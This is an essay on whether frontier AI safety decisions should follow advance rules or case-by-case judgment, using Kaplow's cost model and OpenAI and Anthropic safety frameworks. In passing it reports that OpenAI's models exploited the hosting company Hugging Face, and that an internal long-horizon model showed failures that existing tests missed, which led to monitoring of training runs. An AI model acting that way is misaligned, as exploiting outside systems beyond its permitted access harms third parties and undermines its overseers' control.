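# Fixed Rules or Judgment at Decision Time in Frontier AI: Decision Frequency and the Timing of Information

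## Frontier AI decisions, rules and standards

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States. For each model, someone has to decide whether to train it further, whether to let the company's staff use it, whether to release it, and whether to restrict it. Some of these models may be able to help a user build a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, so developers test for dangerous abilities during this process. A company or government can set in advance the conditions under which a model may go ahead or must stop, or it can wait for the test results and judge the case then.

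Lawyers and economists call this the choice between rules and standards. They usually advise using rules for frequent, similar decisions and standards for rare, varied ones. Decisions about frontier models look rare, and the people who make them have fresh evidence, so this advice seems to favor judgment at decision time. Whether it does depends partly on what "rule" and "standard" mean.

### Rules and standards

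The legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. With a rule, this happens before anyone acts, whereas with a standard it happens afterwards, when a court judges what somebody did. A common example is speed on an expressway. If a legislature forbids driving faster than 55 miles per hour, a court has only to establish how fast the car was going. If the legislature forbids "excessive speed", the court must also decide what speed was excessive on that road on that day.

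A speed limit of 55 and a ban on "excessive speed" are both written before anyone drives, but they differ in when someone works out which speeds are acceptable. To set the limit at 55, a legislature has to study roads, braking distances and the cost of slower travel, and decide once for everybody. If it bans "excessive speed" instead, it leaves that work to the courts, which do it only for the cases that reach them. In Kaplow's economic analysis of this difference, rules usually cost more to write, standards cost more to interpret and apply, and people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

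For a frontier model, "do not release if the model passes test X" is a rule, provided someone has chosen the test and the pass mark before the case arises. "Do not release if the risk is unacceptable" is a standard. Decisions under the test-based rule still depend on evidence. The rule's author can set a different response in advance for each foreseen test result, which makes it an if-then rule, and the actual result then determines which response applies.

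OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a small-scale if-then rule that the company uses when monitoring its training runs. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The teams still have to judge whether the alarm is false, but the company set the time limit and the default of pausing in advance.

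### Timing and detail

Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behavior from when somebody supplies those distinctions. In everyday speech a rule is precise and a standard is vague, but in Kaplow's terms either can be simple or complex, as these invented examples show.

| | Driving | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | No faster than 55 miles per hour | No release if the model passes test X |
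| Complex rule | A published schedule of limits by road, weather, vehicle and hour | A published schedule of twelve tests, with a pass mark for each and a required safeguard for every combination of results |
| Simple standard | No excessive speed; the court looks only at how fast other cars were going | No release if the risk is unacceptable; the decision-maker looks only at how far the model outperforms its predecessor |
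| Complex standard | No excessive speed; the court weighs visibility, traffic, tires and the driver's reasons | No release if the risk is unacceptable; the decision-maker weighs test results, safeguards, rival models and expected benefits |

Confusing the two questions leads to misdirected complaints. A speed limit of 55 penalizes a careful driver doing 60 on an empty road at noon but not one doing 50 in thick fog. Much of the fault lies in the simplicity of this particular rule, though critics count it against rules in general. A schedule with a lower limit for fog would fix the problem and still be a rule, while a court that considered only one factor would make similar errors. Likewise, someone who objects that a pass mark on one test is a crude measure of danger is objecting to the use of one test. The objection applies to advance rules in general only where nobody could have written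 the missing detail beforehand, because nobody had yet seen a model for which it mattered.

Writers on AI regulation often use a different contrast, between principles and rules. *From Principles to Rules*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, places requirements on a spectrum from high-level principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", to specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. It recommends starting with principles under close supervision and becoming more rule-based over time, because it assumes that the risks are changing fast and many safety practices are still young.

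By Kaplow's definitions, that advice conflates timing with detail. A broad principle is effectively a rule if the regulator publishes full guidance before any developer acts, and a standard if the regulator gives no guidance until a dispute arises. The concern in the GovAI paper that specific rules soon go out of date is also about timing, because detail that a decision-maker supplies at the time of the decision has had no time to become outdated.

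### Thresholds, evaluations and determinations

Most requirements for frontier models today are in safety frameworks, documents in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it will watch for, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. Two leading examples are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic describes as voluntary.

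A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer needs stronger safeguards or has to halt. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons likely related to automation. Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026 and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

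Evaluations test how close a model is to a capability threshold. Under its framework, OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every covered model before deployment, and adds slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or probing by human experts, where it wants more evidence. The automated tests have scores chosen in advance, which OpenAI calls indicative thresholds. A result above one of these scores suggests that the model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities.

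A determination is the finding that a particular model has or has not reached a threshold, and both frameworks rely on judgment to make it. OpenAI uses the indicative scores to inform the finding, but also relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their systems are safe, but admits that they may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

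In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but added that confidently ruling out a crossing required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A threshold written years earlier may therefore still be a standard by Kaplow's test, if people work out what it means only when they have a model to assess.

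The prescribed responses also mix rules and judgment. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" of any model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The halt is a rule, but in 2025 the company had not yet written the condition for lifting it. At the High level, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment, and people inside the company judge what is sufficient. Many of the firm numbers in Anthropic's policy concern procedure, such as a public risk report every three to six months and unredacted copies for at least 200 employees, while whether a model's benefits justify its risks is still a matter of judgment.

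### What there is to decide, and who decides

Release is the most visible decision about a frontier model, but developers also make decisions before it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections at each stage. In August that year, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that it was keeping its largest planned run on hold. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If that becomes normal practice, developers will make several decisions about a single model before the public hears of it.

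The developer makes most of these decisions. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects, and a board committee provides oversight. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of its scaling policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, must also explicitly approve when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models pose anyway.

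GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices match Californian and European requirements. The company kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach, including for internal practices that go beyond the law.

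Much of what follows therefore concerns rules that companies write for themselves. Kaplow wrote about legal commands, which individuals interpret and adjudicators apply. People also have to write a company's framework and apply it to each case, so the same questions of cost and timing arise. The comparison is imperfect because a legislature writes speed limits for a large population of drivers, whereas a developer writes a safety framework mostly to bind itself.

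### Five dates

A frontier decision has five dates:

1. Somebody writes the threshold.
2. The developer trains the model.
3. The developer, sometimes with outside testers, evaluates the model.
4. The decision-maker determines whether the model has reached the threshold and decides what to do.
5. The consequences appear.

OpenAI wrote most of the framework it applied to its model Astra long before it had the key test results. It first published the framework in December 2023, and most of the document still dated from that year when OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The key evaluations took place over a few days early that month. On the evening of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier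 of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), along with stricter security controls and a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that the model met the threshold, the first model the company had placed at that level. The provisional finding came about 32 months after the first framework but only days after the tests, and OpenAI took its first precautions more than three weeks before its firm determination.

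In practice the dates overlap. A developer can test a checkpoint, a saved intermediate version of a model, and then decide whether to continue training. That decision covers the next stretch of training, and the developer evaluates the model and decides again before internal use and before release. Consequences can also come before release. After an incident in which its models exploited the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI temporarily stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet.

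Decision time is the point after a model has been evaluated and before the developer takes the step under review. The developer decides what a standard requires at that point, whereas in Kaplow's legal model a court decides after the driver has driven. The developer is like a driver who checks the weather, traffic and brakes and decides what speed would be excessive that day before entering the expressway.

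A driver subject to a legal standard has to predict how a court will later apply it, and may get this wrong or pay a lawyer for a better prediction. In Kaplow's analysis, this is a large part of why standards are costly. A developer that interprets its own standard before acting doesn't have to predict a court's ruling, at least under its own framework, but it still has to pay for the inquiry each time it releases a new model.

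Decision-makers also differ in what they know. A legislature knows what driving is generally like, while a court knows what a particular driver did and whether anybody was hurt. The developer's knowledge falls between the two. It has test results for the model in question, which nobody had in 2023, but it doesn't know what will happen after release. The developer can still change what it does in response to those results, whereas a court rules after the driver has acted. How useful the results are depends on how well the tests predict harm.

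A court also has no stake in the driver's journey, but the company that decides whether a risk is acceptable will usually earn money from the release. The change in timing therefore changes who applies the standard, and it introduces a conflict of interest that can largely be left out of a model built around courts.

AI decisions can still be judged after the event, and a lawsuit over a careless release would apply a standard in Kaplow's original sense. But OpenAI wrote its framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it tracks only those whose effects would be immediate or beyond remedy. No court could undo such harm, and few companies could pay for it. For decisions with those stakes, the practical choice is between judging when the threshold is written and judging after the test results come in, both of which happen before the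 act. The lawyers' terms "ex ante" and "ex post" are awkward here because judgment at decision time is ex post relative to writing the threshold but ex ante relative to any harm the model might do.

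## The cost model: why rare decisions favor standards

The advice to use rules for frequent decisions and standards for rare ones comes from comparing how much work each takes. Lawmakers work out the content of a rule once, however many cases follow, while people applying a standard must work out its content again in each case. A rule takes a lot of work up front, and that effort is worthwhile only if enough similar cases come up.

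### Early versions of the argument

Lawyers debated rules and standards long before economists did. In one of the first economic treatments, *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), the economist Isaac Ehrlich and the legal scholar Richard Posner argued that lawmakers choose between precise rules and general standards largely to keep costs down. A precise law takes more work to write, but people need less help to understand it and courts need less time to apply it.

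Nine years later, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, the law professor Colin Diver considered a regulator who must decide when airline pilots retire. The regulator wants pilots to stop flying once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of replacing them. It could forbid anyone to fly after turning 60, forbid anyone to fly who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", or publish tables that disqualify pilots by combinations of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measures.

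Everyone understands the age limit, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may let some continue who should stop. The ban on unreasonable risk comes closest to what the regulator wants, but people will interpret it differently from case to case. The tables may separate safe pilots from unsafe ones accurately, but they are laborious to use. Diver doubted that any wording could avoid these tradeoffs. An exception for especially fit sixty-year-olds, for instance, still requires someone to decide who counts as fit. Diver therefore proposed that the regulator estimate the social costs and benefits of each version and choose the one with the greatest net benefit.

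"Do not release if the risk is unacceptable" has much the same strengths and weaknesses as the ban on unreasonable risk. But Diver's three versions differ in both detail and timing, so comparing them does not show how much timing alone matters. In 1992 Kaplow built a model that isolated timing.

### Three stages and two kinds of chemical

In Kaplow's model, a government makes a law, people decide how to act, and an authority applies the law to what they did. The choice between a rule and a standard changes the cost of each stage, as Kaplow illustrates with the disposal of hazardous chemicals.

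To write a rule, the government has to study which substances are hazardous and in what amounts, and then publish a list. A standard that just bans the release of "hazardous substances" is cheaper to write because the government can put off those studies.

A business with a drum of used fluid then has to decide what to do with it. Under the rule it consults the list, while under the standard it has to study the fluid, pay somebody to predict how a court would rule, or guess. Some businesses that guess will avoid a harmless method of disposal because they fear a penalty, and others will use a harmful one because they think a penalty unlikely. A rule reduces both mistakes, provided people think it is worth looking up.

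If a dispute follows, an adjudicator applying the rule also checks the list. An adjudicator applying the standard has to find out whether the fluid is hazardous, and may repeat work that the business and earlier adjudicators did.

Kaplow recommends a rule for the disposal of dry-cleaning and automotive fluids. Many small establishments use them, few could work out the effects on their own, and it would be expensive for each to try. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, the government may do better to wait. To write a rule in advance, it would have to study many possible ways of disposing of the substance, most of which may never occur.

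### The model

An appendix to Kaplow's 1992 article turns this reasoning into algebra. The main quantities are:

- *k*, the extra cost of writing a rule rather than a standard
- *n*, the number of people who will act under the law
- *c*, the extra cost to each of them of getting advice about a standard
- *p*, the chance that any one act leads to a legal proceeding
- *e*, the extra cost of applying a standard in a proceeding

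Suppose first that everyone takes advice, whichever form the law has. The standard then costs an extra *nc* in advice. It leads to *np* proceedings on average, which cost an extra *npe*. The rule is more expensive overall only if

*k* > *nc* + *npe*.

An example with invented figures shows how strongly the result depends on *n*. Suppose a list of hazardous fluids costs 1 million dollars more to write than a general ban, but saves each business 200 dollars in advice. Suppose also that one business in a hundred ends up in a proceeding, and that the list makes each proceeding 5,000 dollars cheaper. With 20,000 businesses, the list saves 4 million dollars in advice and 1 million in proceedings, five times its extra cost. With 50 businesses, it saves only 12,500 dollars, and the government would have been better off with the general ban.

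If nobody takes advice under either form, the term *nc* disappears and the rule costs more when *k* > *npe*. In most areas of law, few acts lead to proceedings, so the rule must govern many more acts before it costs less than the standard. *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* (1997), by the law professor Eric Posner, explains the intuition that where accidents are few and courts can assess them efficiently, a legislature should not pay for research into every harmful consequence in advance.

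People may also take advice about a rule but not about a standard, because the rule is cheaper to look up. The rule then adds the cost of that advice, but it also leads people to choose better precautions. If *g* is the average gain from those precautions, net of the price of the advice, the rule costs more only when *k* exceeds *ng* plus any saving on proceedings. That saving depends partly on the number of proceedings, which changes because people who know the law cause a different number of accidents. People pay for advice only when they expect to gain from it. According to Kaplow, their gain matches society's in the simplest case, where they must pay for all the harm they cause and courts make no predictable errors.

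Real populations contain all three kinds of people, so the answer depends on how many there are of each. In every case, though, *n* multiplies the savings from a rule and leaves *k* unchanged. *Regulation versus Litigation*, a later paper, makes the same point in business terms, arguing that rules have "heavy fixed costs" but that clear rules with heavy penalties have low marginal costs, because people comply without many proceedings.

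*n* counts only similar cases, including those that never reach court. Kaplow points out that an activity can be very frequent even if courts rarely hear about it, because most people comply, most violations do no harm, or the parties settle. A rule may do a great deal of good in such a field. Conversely, courts hear many negligence cases, but some kinds of negligence involve situations so unusual that nobody would have expected them to arise even once. A hundred such cases do not make *n* equal to 100, because no single rule could have settled them.

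### Precedent

When a court applies a standard, its ruling often guides later cases too. If it finds that a certain solvent is hazardous, later businesses can look up the ruling and later courts can follow it. Kaplow describes precedent as converting a standard, perhaps only partially, into a rule. After the ruling, *c* and *e* fall, so later cases add less to the cost of the standard than the formula suggests.

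The number of cases still matters, because people have to act before the first ruling. If one act in a thousand leads to a proceeding, about a thousand businesses will on average have paid for their own advice, or guessed, by the time a court first considers the question. The more often people act, the more of them have to pay for advice or guess during any given delay. The court also has to do much the same research as a rule-writer, only later, if its ruling is to guide others well.

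Delay helps if people learn something in the meantime, either about the right answer or about whether the question is important enough to settle. Kaplow doubts that courts learn much this way. Many precedents rest on little more information than was available at the start, and a court that waits for a suitable case may learn only the facts of that case. A government that wants more information can commission a study immediately.

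Precedents also lose value. Landes and Posner, in *Legal Precedent*, compare the body of past decisions to a stock of capital that depreciates as conditions arise that earlier judges did not foresee. In a field that changes quickly, a ruling will guide fewer later cases before it goes out of date. A written rule also goes out of date, so *n* should count only the like cases that come up before somebody has to rewrite it. Kaplow adds that the prospect of revision makes a rule less valuable but not worthless. Tax codes are detailed and legislatures often amend them, yet taxpayers still benefit from knowing this year's version.

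A developer's earlier decisions can serve as precedents for later ones. Once a developer has explained why one model fell short of a capability threshold, it can reuse much of that reasoning for a similar model. The earlier reasoning may save little work if the next model has abilities it didn't cover.

### Review before the act

Kaplow designed the model for conduct that courts judge afterwards. He notes that licenses differ because an authority decides on them before the activity begins. The distinction between working out the law before and after the event "may be moot" for licenses, since the authority decides before any consequences occur, whether it uses a rule or a standard. The authority still has to choose between settling a question once for a whole class of cases and considering it again in each case.

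A frontier decision resembles a license in this respect, even when a company issues the license to itself. The model needs only a few changes. Now *n* is the number of like decisions that arise while the rule is in force. The extra cost of advice, *c*, becomes the extra work that the team behind a model has to do to make its case under an open standard. The extra cost of applying the standard, *e*, falls on whoever reviews that case. Because somebody reviews every decision, *p* equals 1. The rule then costs more only if *k* > *n*(*c* + *e*), and the break-even frequency is

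*k* / (*c* + *e*).

In an invented example, a rule for a certain kind of release costs $6 million more to write than a standard, and each decision under the standard costs an extra $0.75 million to prepare and review. The break-even frequency is 6 / 0.75, or 8 decisions.

| Like decisions | Extra cost of the rule | Extra cost of the standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 million | 2.25 million | The rule costs 3.75 million more |
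| 8 | 6 million | 6 million | No difference |
| 12 | 6 million | 9 million | The rule saves 3 million |

Reviewing every case makes rules more attractive than they would be in an ordinary court system. Suppose the standard's extra cost of 0.75 million dollars per decision consists of 0.25 million for preparation and 0.5 million for review. If reviewers looked at only one case in ten, the average extra cost would fall to 0.3 million dollars, and the rule would break even after 20 decisions instead of 8.

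Prior review also removes much of the benefit of using rules to guide behavior, because a reviewer can prevent a mistaken release. Some benefit remains, because a team that knows the pass mark a year ahead can build the required safeguards in time and may abandon a plan that has no chance of approval.

The value of *k* is easy to overestimate because it covers only the work that a rule requires and a standard does not. A developer that would build and run the same tests under either form should count only the cost of choosing the pass mark and the response to each result. If that cost were 1.5 million dollars, the rule would break even at 2 decisions. OpenAI's half-hour limit for ruling out a false alarm during training may have cost very little to write, and simple rules like this one could break even after a handful of uses.

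Detailed if-then rules are more likely to waste money. Suppose the 6 million dollars pays for twelve clauses at half a million each, and each decision uses one clause. After three decisions, the company has used at most three clauses and spent at least 4.5 million dollars on clauses it hasn't used. Under a standard, it would have paid to answer only the questions it faced.

Precedent raises the break-even frequency. If each decision under the standard makes the next one 10 percent cheaper to prepare and review, the rule pays for itself at the sixteenth decision instead of the eighth. At 20 percent, the extra cost of the standard never totals more than 3.75 million dollars, so the rule never pays for itself. New kinds of model would slow or undo this learning.

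Cooperation between developers, by contrast, favors rules. Three companies that each expect to make four similar decisions would each find the rule too expensive. If they shared the cost of writing it and applied it to all twelve decisions, they would save $3 million in total. Finding out how many frontier decisions are similar enough to share a rule requires looking at the record, because the number can't be derived from the model.

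### How much the result should count

Eric Posner doubts that lawmakers can use the model. To apply it, they have to estimate the cost of writing a rule, the cost of enforcing a standard, the price of legal advice, the chance of an accident with and without that advice, and the harm an accident would do. Gathering these figures also costs money, so lawmakers must first decide whether to gather them or guess, and that decision has its own cost. Posner calls this an infinite regress. A legislature that did enough research to estimate every figure would also have learned what the rule should say, and might as well enact that rule.

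Posner adds that courts and legislatures do not behave as the model implies. Courts tend to derive a rule when earlier cases with similar facts had the same outcome, and to fall back on a standard when earlier cases are few or inconsistent. Legislatures mostly copy older laws.

The regress is a serious problem only when the costs are close. In the invented example, a company that expects three similar decisions would save money with the rule only if *k* were below 2.25 million dollars. Its estimate of 6 million could be more than twice too high and the standard would still be cheaper. A rough guess is therefore enough, and the company does not need to pay to find out whether a study is worth doing. If it expected about eight decisions, a guess could easily be wrong, but the mistake would cost little. Copying another company's pass mark reduces *k* by avoiding most of the drafting cost, but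 the copied answer may not fit the company's own models.

A bigger limitation is that *k*, *c* and *e* are administrative costs, which are tiny compared with the harms that frontier safety frameworks exist to prevent. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 billion dollars, raising its probability by about 1 in 27,000 would cancel out the 3.75 million dollars that a company would save by using a standard for three decisions. Any larger difference in risk between a rule and a standard would outweigh that saving. A similarly small change in probability would cancel out the 3 million dollars that a rule saves over twelve decisions. The break-even frequency might therefore settle the choice for low-stakes paperwork, but for a release that could cause a catastrophe, it matters only if the rule and the standard are about equally safe.

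Kaplow's reasoning about effort carries over better. Careful design is more valuable when people will reuse it, so a government should put more work into a rule that will govern thousands of acts than into one that will govern three. Kaplow likewise argues that a court deciding an ordinary one-off case should not put much effort into weighing every possible factor unless it means to set a precedent. Rules are therefore often more refined in practice than standards, even though a standard in theory lets the adjudicator consider everything.

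The importance of a decision can also justify effort, even if the decision is rare. A study that a company will use only once may be worth doing if it improves a decision on which many lives depend. The rarity of frontier decisions therefore doesn't justify making them casually.

Higher stakes do not by themselves favor rules or standards. If they justify doubling the work of writing the rule and of judging each case, *k* rises to 12 million dollars and *c* + *e* to 1.5 million, and the break-even frequency is still 8. Higher stakes shift the balance only if extra effort achieves more at one stage than at the other. A decision-maker who spends 10 million dollars may learn more that is useful than a rule-writer who spends the same amount, because only the decision-maker can examine the finished model.

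Kaplow's basic model leaves this possibility out by assuming, for simplicity, that the right content of the law is the same whether someone works it out before or after people act. A standard then gives the same answers as a rule, at a different cost. The assumption is reasonable for a common solvent, whose toxicity a laboratory can measure before anyone writes the list. It is much less reasonable for a frontier model, which may not exist when a company writes its threshold and may have abilities that nobody planned to test.

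The basic model also assumes that whoever applies the standard is unbiased. Kaplow recognizes elsewhere that officials may have their own interests, for example when regulators care more about their own costs than the public's. Diver names imperfect information and a gap between private and social preferences as the two failures most likely to produce badly drafted regulations. A frontier developer can have both problems, and its conflict of interest can affect how a standard is applied as well as how a rule is drafted.

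## How often frontier decisions recur

The argument for standards assumes that frontier decisions are rare, but even a small number can justify a rule. Kaplow counts only like cases and suggests that a type of act that arises "even a dozen times" may be enough. In the invented example, a rule costs 6 million dollars more to write than a standard, and each decision under the standard costs an extra 0.75 million, so the rule breaks even at eight decisions. No AI developer makes decisions as often as a traffic court, but a developer that releases a new model every month could reach eight within a year.

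### Counting releases

The table below counts general-purpose models that three developers released, publicly or only to selected partners, between January 2025 and October 2026. Products that share one underlying model count once. The count excludes updated versions of a model and specialized versions for work such as coding or cybersecurity.

| Developer | 2025 | January to October 2026 | Total |
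|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| OpenAI | at least 7 | at least 9 | at least 16 |
| Google DeepMind | at least 4 | not counted | at least 4 |

The total of at least 39 is a lower bound, partly because it omits Google DeepMind's 2026 releases. The figures for Anthropic are the most complete. Anthropic (2026) summarizes 15 releases from November 2025 to October 2026 in its Transparency Hub. These releases cover 13 underlying models, because Anthropic released two of the models under two names each, as Fable with stricter safeguards for the public and as Mythos for approved users. Six earlier models from 2025, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Haiku 4.5, bring Anthropic's total to 19.

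OpenAI's figure for 2026 consists of GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5, three GPT-5.6 models, three GPT-6 models and GPT-6.1 Terra. Counting updates and specialized versions would raise it considerably. *Deployment safety*, the company's web page of safety documents, listed two updates to GPT-6 models from October 2026 alone, as well as a cybersecurity version.

Developers make more threshold determinations than releases because they judge each model against several thresholds. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI assessed three models in three fields, so one launch required nine determinations. It treated all three models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and none as High in AI self-improvement. Counting all nine as like cases would exaggerate how often decisions recur, because a rule about biological weapons doesn't apply to self-improvement. The useful figure is how many times a developer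 has faced the same question about the same threshold.

### Which cases are alike

In the twelve months to October 2026, Anthropic had to decide 13 times whether a model needed the safeguards for its lower chemical and biological weapons threshold, and it applied them to all 13 models. The threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make known weapons. Anthropic changed the threshold's label in 2026 but kept much the same description. At the prices in the invented example, a rule covering those 13 decisions would have saved 3.75 million dollars.

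Anthropic came close to having such a rule, though it did not write one. The company admits that it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes this threshold, so it treats a new model as having the ability if it is at least as capable as earlier models it treated that way. OpenAI has reasoned similarly. In August 2025, it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High in that field as a precaution, as it had done with ChatGPT agent. A year later, OpenAI released new versions of two GPT-5.6 models, reached the same findings as for the July versions and applied the same safeguards.

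A second group of similar cases is models weaker than one the developer has already assessed. Anthropic relied partly on such a comparison for at least six of the 13 models. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed the AI research threshold because Sonnet 5 scored below Mythos 5, which had not crossed it, on every automated test of AI research ability. For Haiku 5.5, a small model, the company ran only automated tests of biological and chemical ability and skipped its usual trials with human experts and participants. A rule could require only the short assessment for any model weaker than one already cleared.

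The rule would need some exceptions. Haiku 5.5 did better than the larger Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on the part of a test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences, so a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at something that matters. Access can differ too. Anthropic offered Opus 4.7 to the public but the more capable Mythos Preview only to a few partners, and it acknowledged that general access meant it had to consider additional risks. The same model can also be run with different settings. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 run with more computing power, and OpenAI generally reused GPT-5.5's safety results but tested the Pro setting separately where it thought the difference could be material.

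These exceptions are fairly easy to write down in advance, because developers have already encountered them. A rule could allow the short assessment only if the new model scores no higher than the old one on any relevant test, reaches no wider a group of users and runs with no more computing power, and require a full assessment otherwise. Such a rule would only require people to recognize when a case is no longer routine, not to foresee a new danger.

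### Internal use and training runs

Most frontier decisions never appear in a list of releases. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that OpenAI had made available for limited internal use. OpenAI paused access after staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed. It then built new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and restored limited access. OpenAI thus made at least three decisions about internal access to this one model.

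Research work can produce even more decisions. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its paused research workloads individually to decide which could safely resume. By mid-August 2026, it had also adopted a requirement that its new monitoring system cover all reinforcement learning and evaluation involving tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. The company estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Someone still has to judge what counts as Sol's level of capability, but after that the requirement applies without a new debate about each run.

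In September 2026, OpenAI added initial guidelines for the safety documentation it wants to see before frontier training runs continue. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because new abilities emerge at each level of AI capability, which makes it hard to be as rigorous as those industries.

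*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report by 卜, describes the review procedure in OpenAI's training safety guidelines. The documentation covers the training meant to align the model, the isolation of the environment it runs in, and live monitoring. A colleague outside the team that wrote the safety case then writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior research and safety leaders, including the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice at the time of the report.

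Much of this procedure consists of rules in Kaplow's sense, because it fixes in advance who writes the dissent, who holds a veto and when a run stops. The requirement that the safety case be good enough is still a standard, which the reviewers interpret for each run. The procedure may be repeated often. Suppose a developer carries out four frontier runs a year and reviews each run once before it starts and twice while it continues. It would hold twelve reviews a year, all requiring the same documents, even if it released only one model.

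### Several companies under one rule

The count rises again if companies share a rule. In the invented example, three companies that split the 6 million dollars would pay 2 million each, and each would break even at its third decision instead of its eighth. If negotiating a common text added 3 million dollars, they would need twelve decisions in total, or four each. The three companies released at least 39 models in 22 months, so if every release raised the same question, they would reach twelve decisions in about seven months.

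A law sets common definitions for developers without requiring them to reach an agreement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, covers frontier models as California's SB 53 defines them and general-purpose models with "systemic risk" under the EU AI Act. The same definitions apply to other developers' models, and legislatures have already drafted them.

The detailed rules inside a safety framework are harder to share. One of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability uses engineering problems that its own staff have solved. The company expects a model that could replace its research staff to score about 85 percent. Another developer could not adopt the same pass mark without access to the problems, and even then the problems might poorly represent its own researchers' work. A requirement to run some test, publish the result and have an outsider check it would be easier to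 share than the pass mark.

### How long a threshold lasts

A count of past decisions can also exaggerate the value of a rule, since a rule saves money only until somebody has to rewrite it. That period can be short, as with laws that place requirements on developers whose models took more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train.

In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. *From Principles to Rules* described the order as covering systems more advanced than any that existed when the paper appeared in 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after 15 months, so the threshold had little time to reduce the need for judgments about individual models.

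Later lawmakers planned for their thresholds and definitions to be revised. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but it lets the European Commission change that figure without new legislation. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and requires the state's technology department to review the law's main definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes to the legislature.

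A computing-power threshold goes out of date partly because developers learn to make smaller models more capable. In October 2026, the small model Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as or higher than Sonnet 5, a larger-class model released in June, on four automated tests related to basic chemical and biological weapons. A threshold based only on size would not have reflected this improvement.

Thresholds defined by ability can also be short-lived. Between its April and July 2026 revisions of the AI research threshold, Anthropic released three to six new models, depending on the exact dates. Tests may stop being useful even sooner. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the automated tests that Anthropic used to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, so the company also surveyed 16 of its researchers. None believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher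 within three months.

Suppose the rule in the invented example lasts for only four decisions. It still costs an extra 6 million dollars to write but now saves only 3 million, so the company would have done better with a standard. If the company had to write three such rules from scratch to cover twelve decisions, it would spend an extra 18 million dollars to save 9 million.

Revising a rule is usually cheaper than starting again. If each of the two later versions cost 1 million dollars, the company would spend 8 million in total and come out 1 million ahead. Once the first version exists, updating it for another four decisions is worthwhile if the update costs less than 3 million dollars. A clause that lets an agency change one number keeps revision cheap if only that number is outdated, but it wouldn't help if computing power itself stopped being a useful sign of danger.

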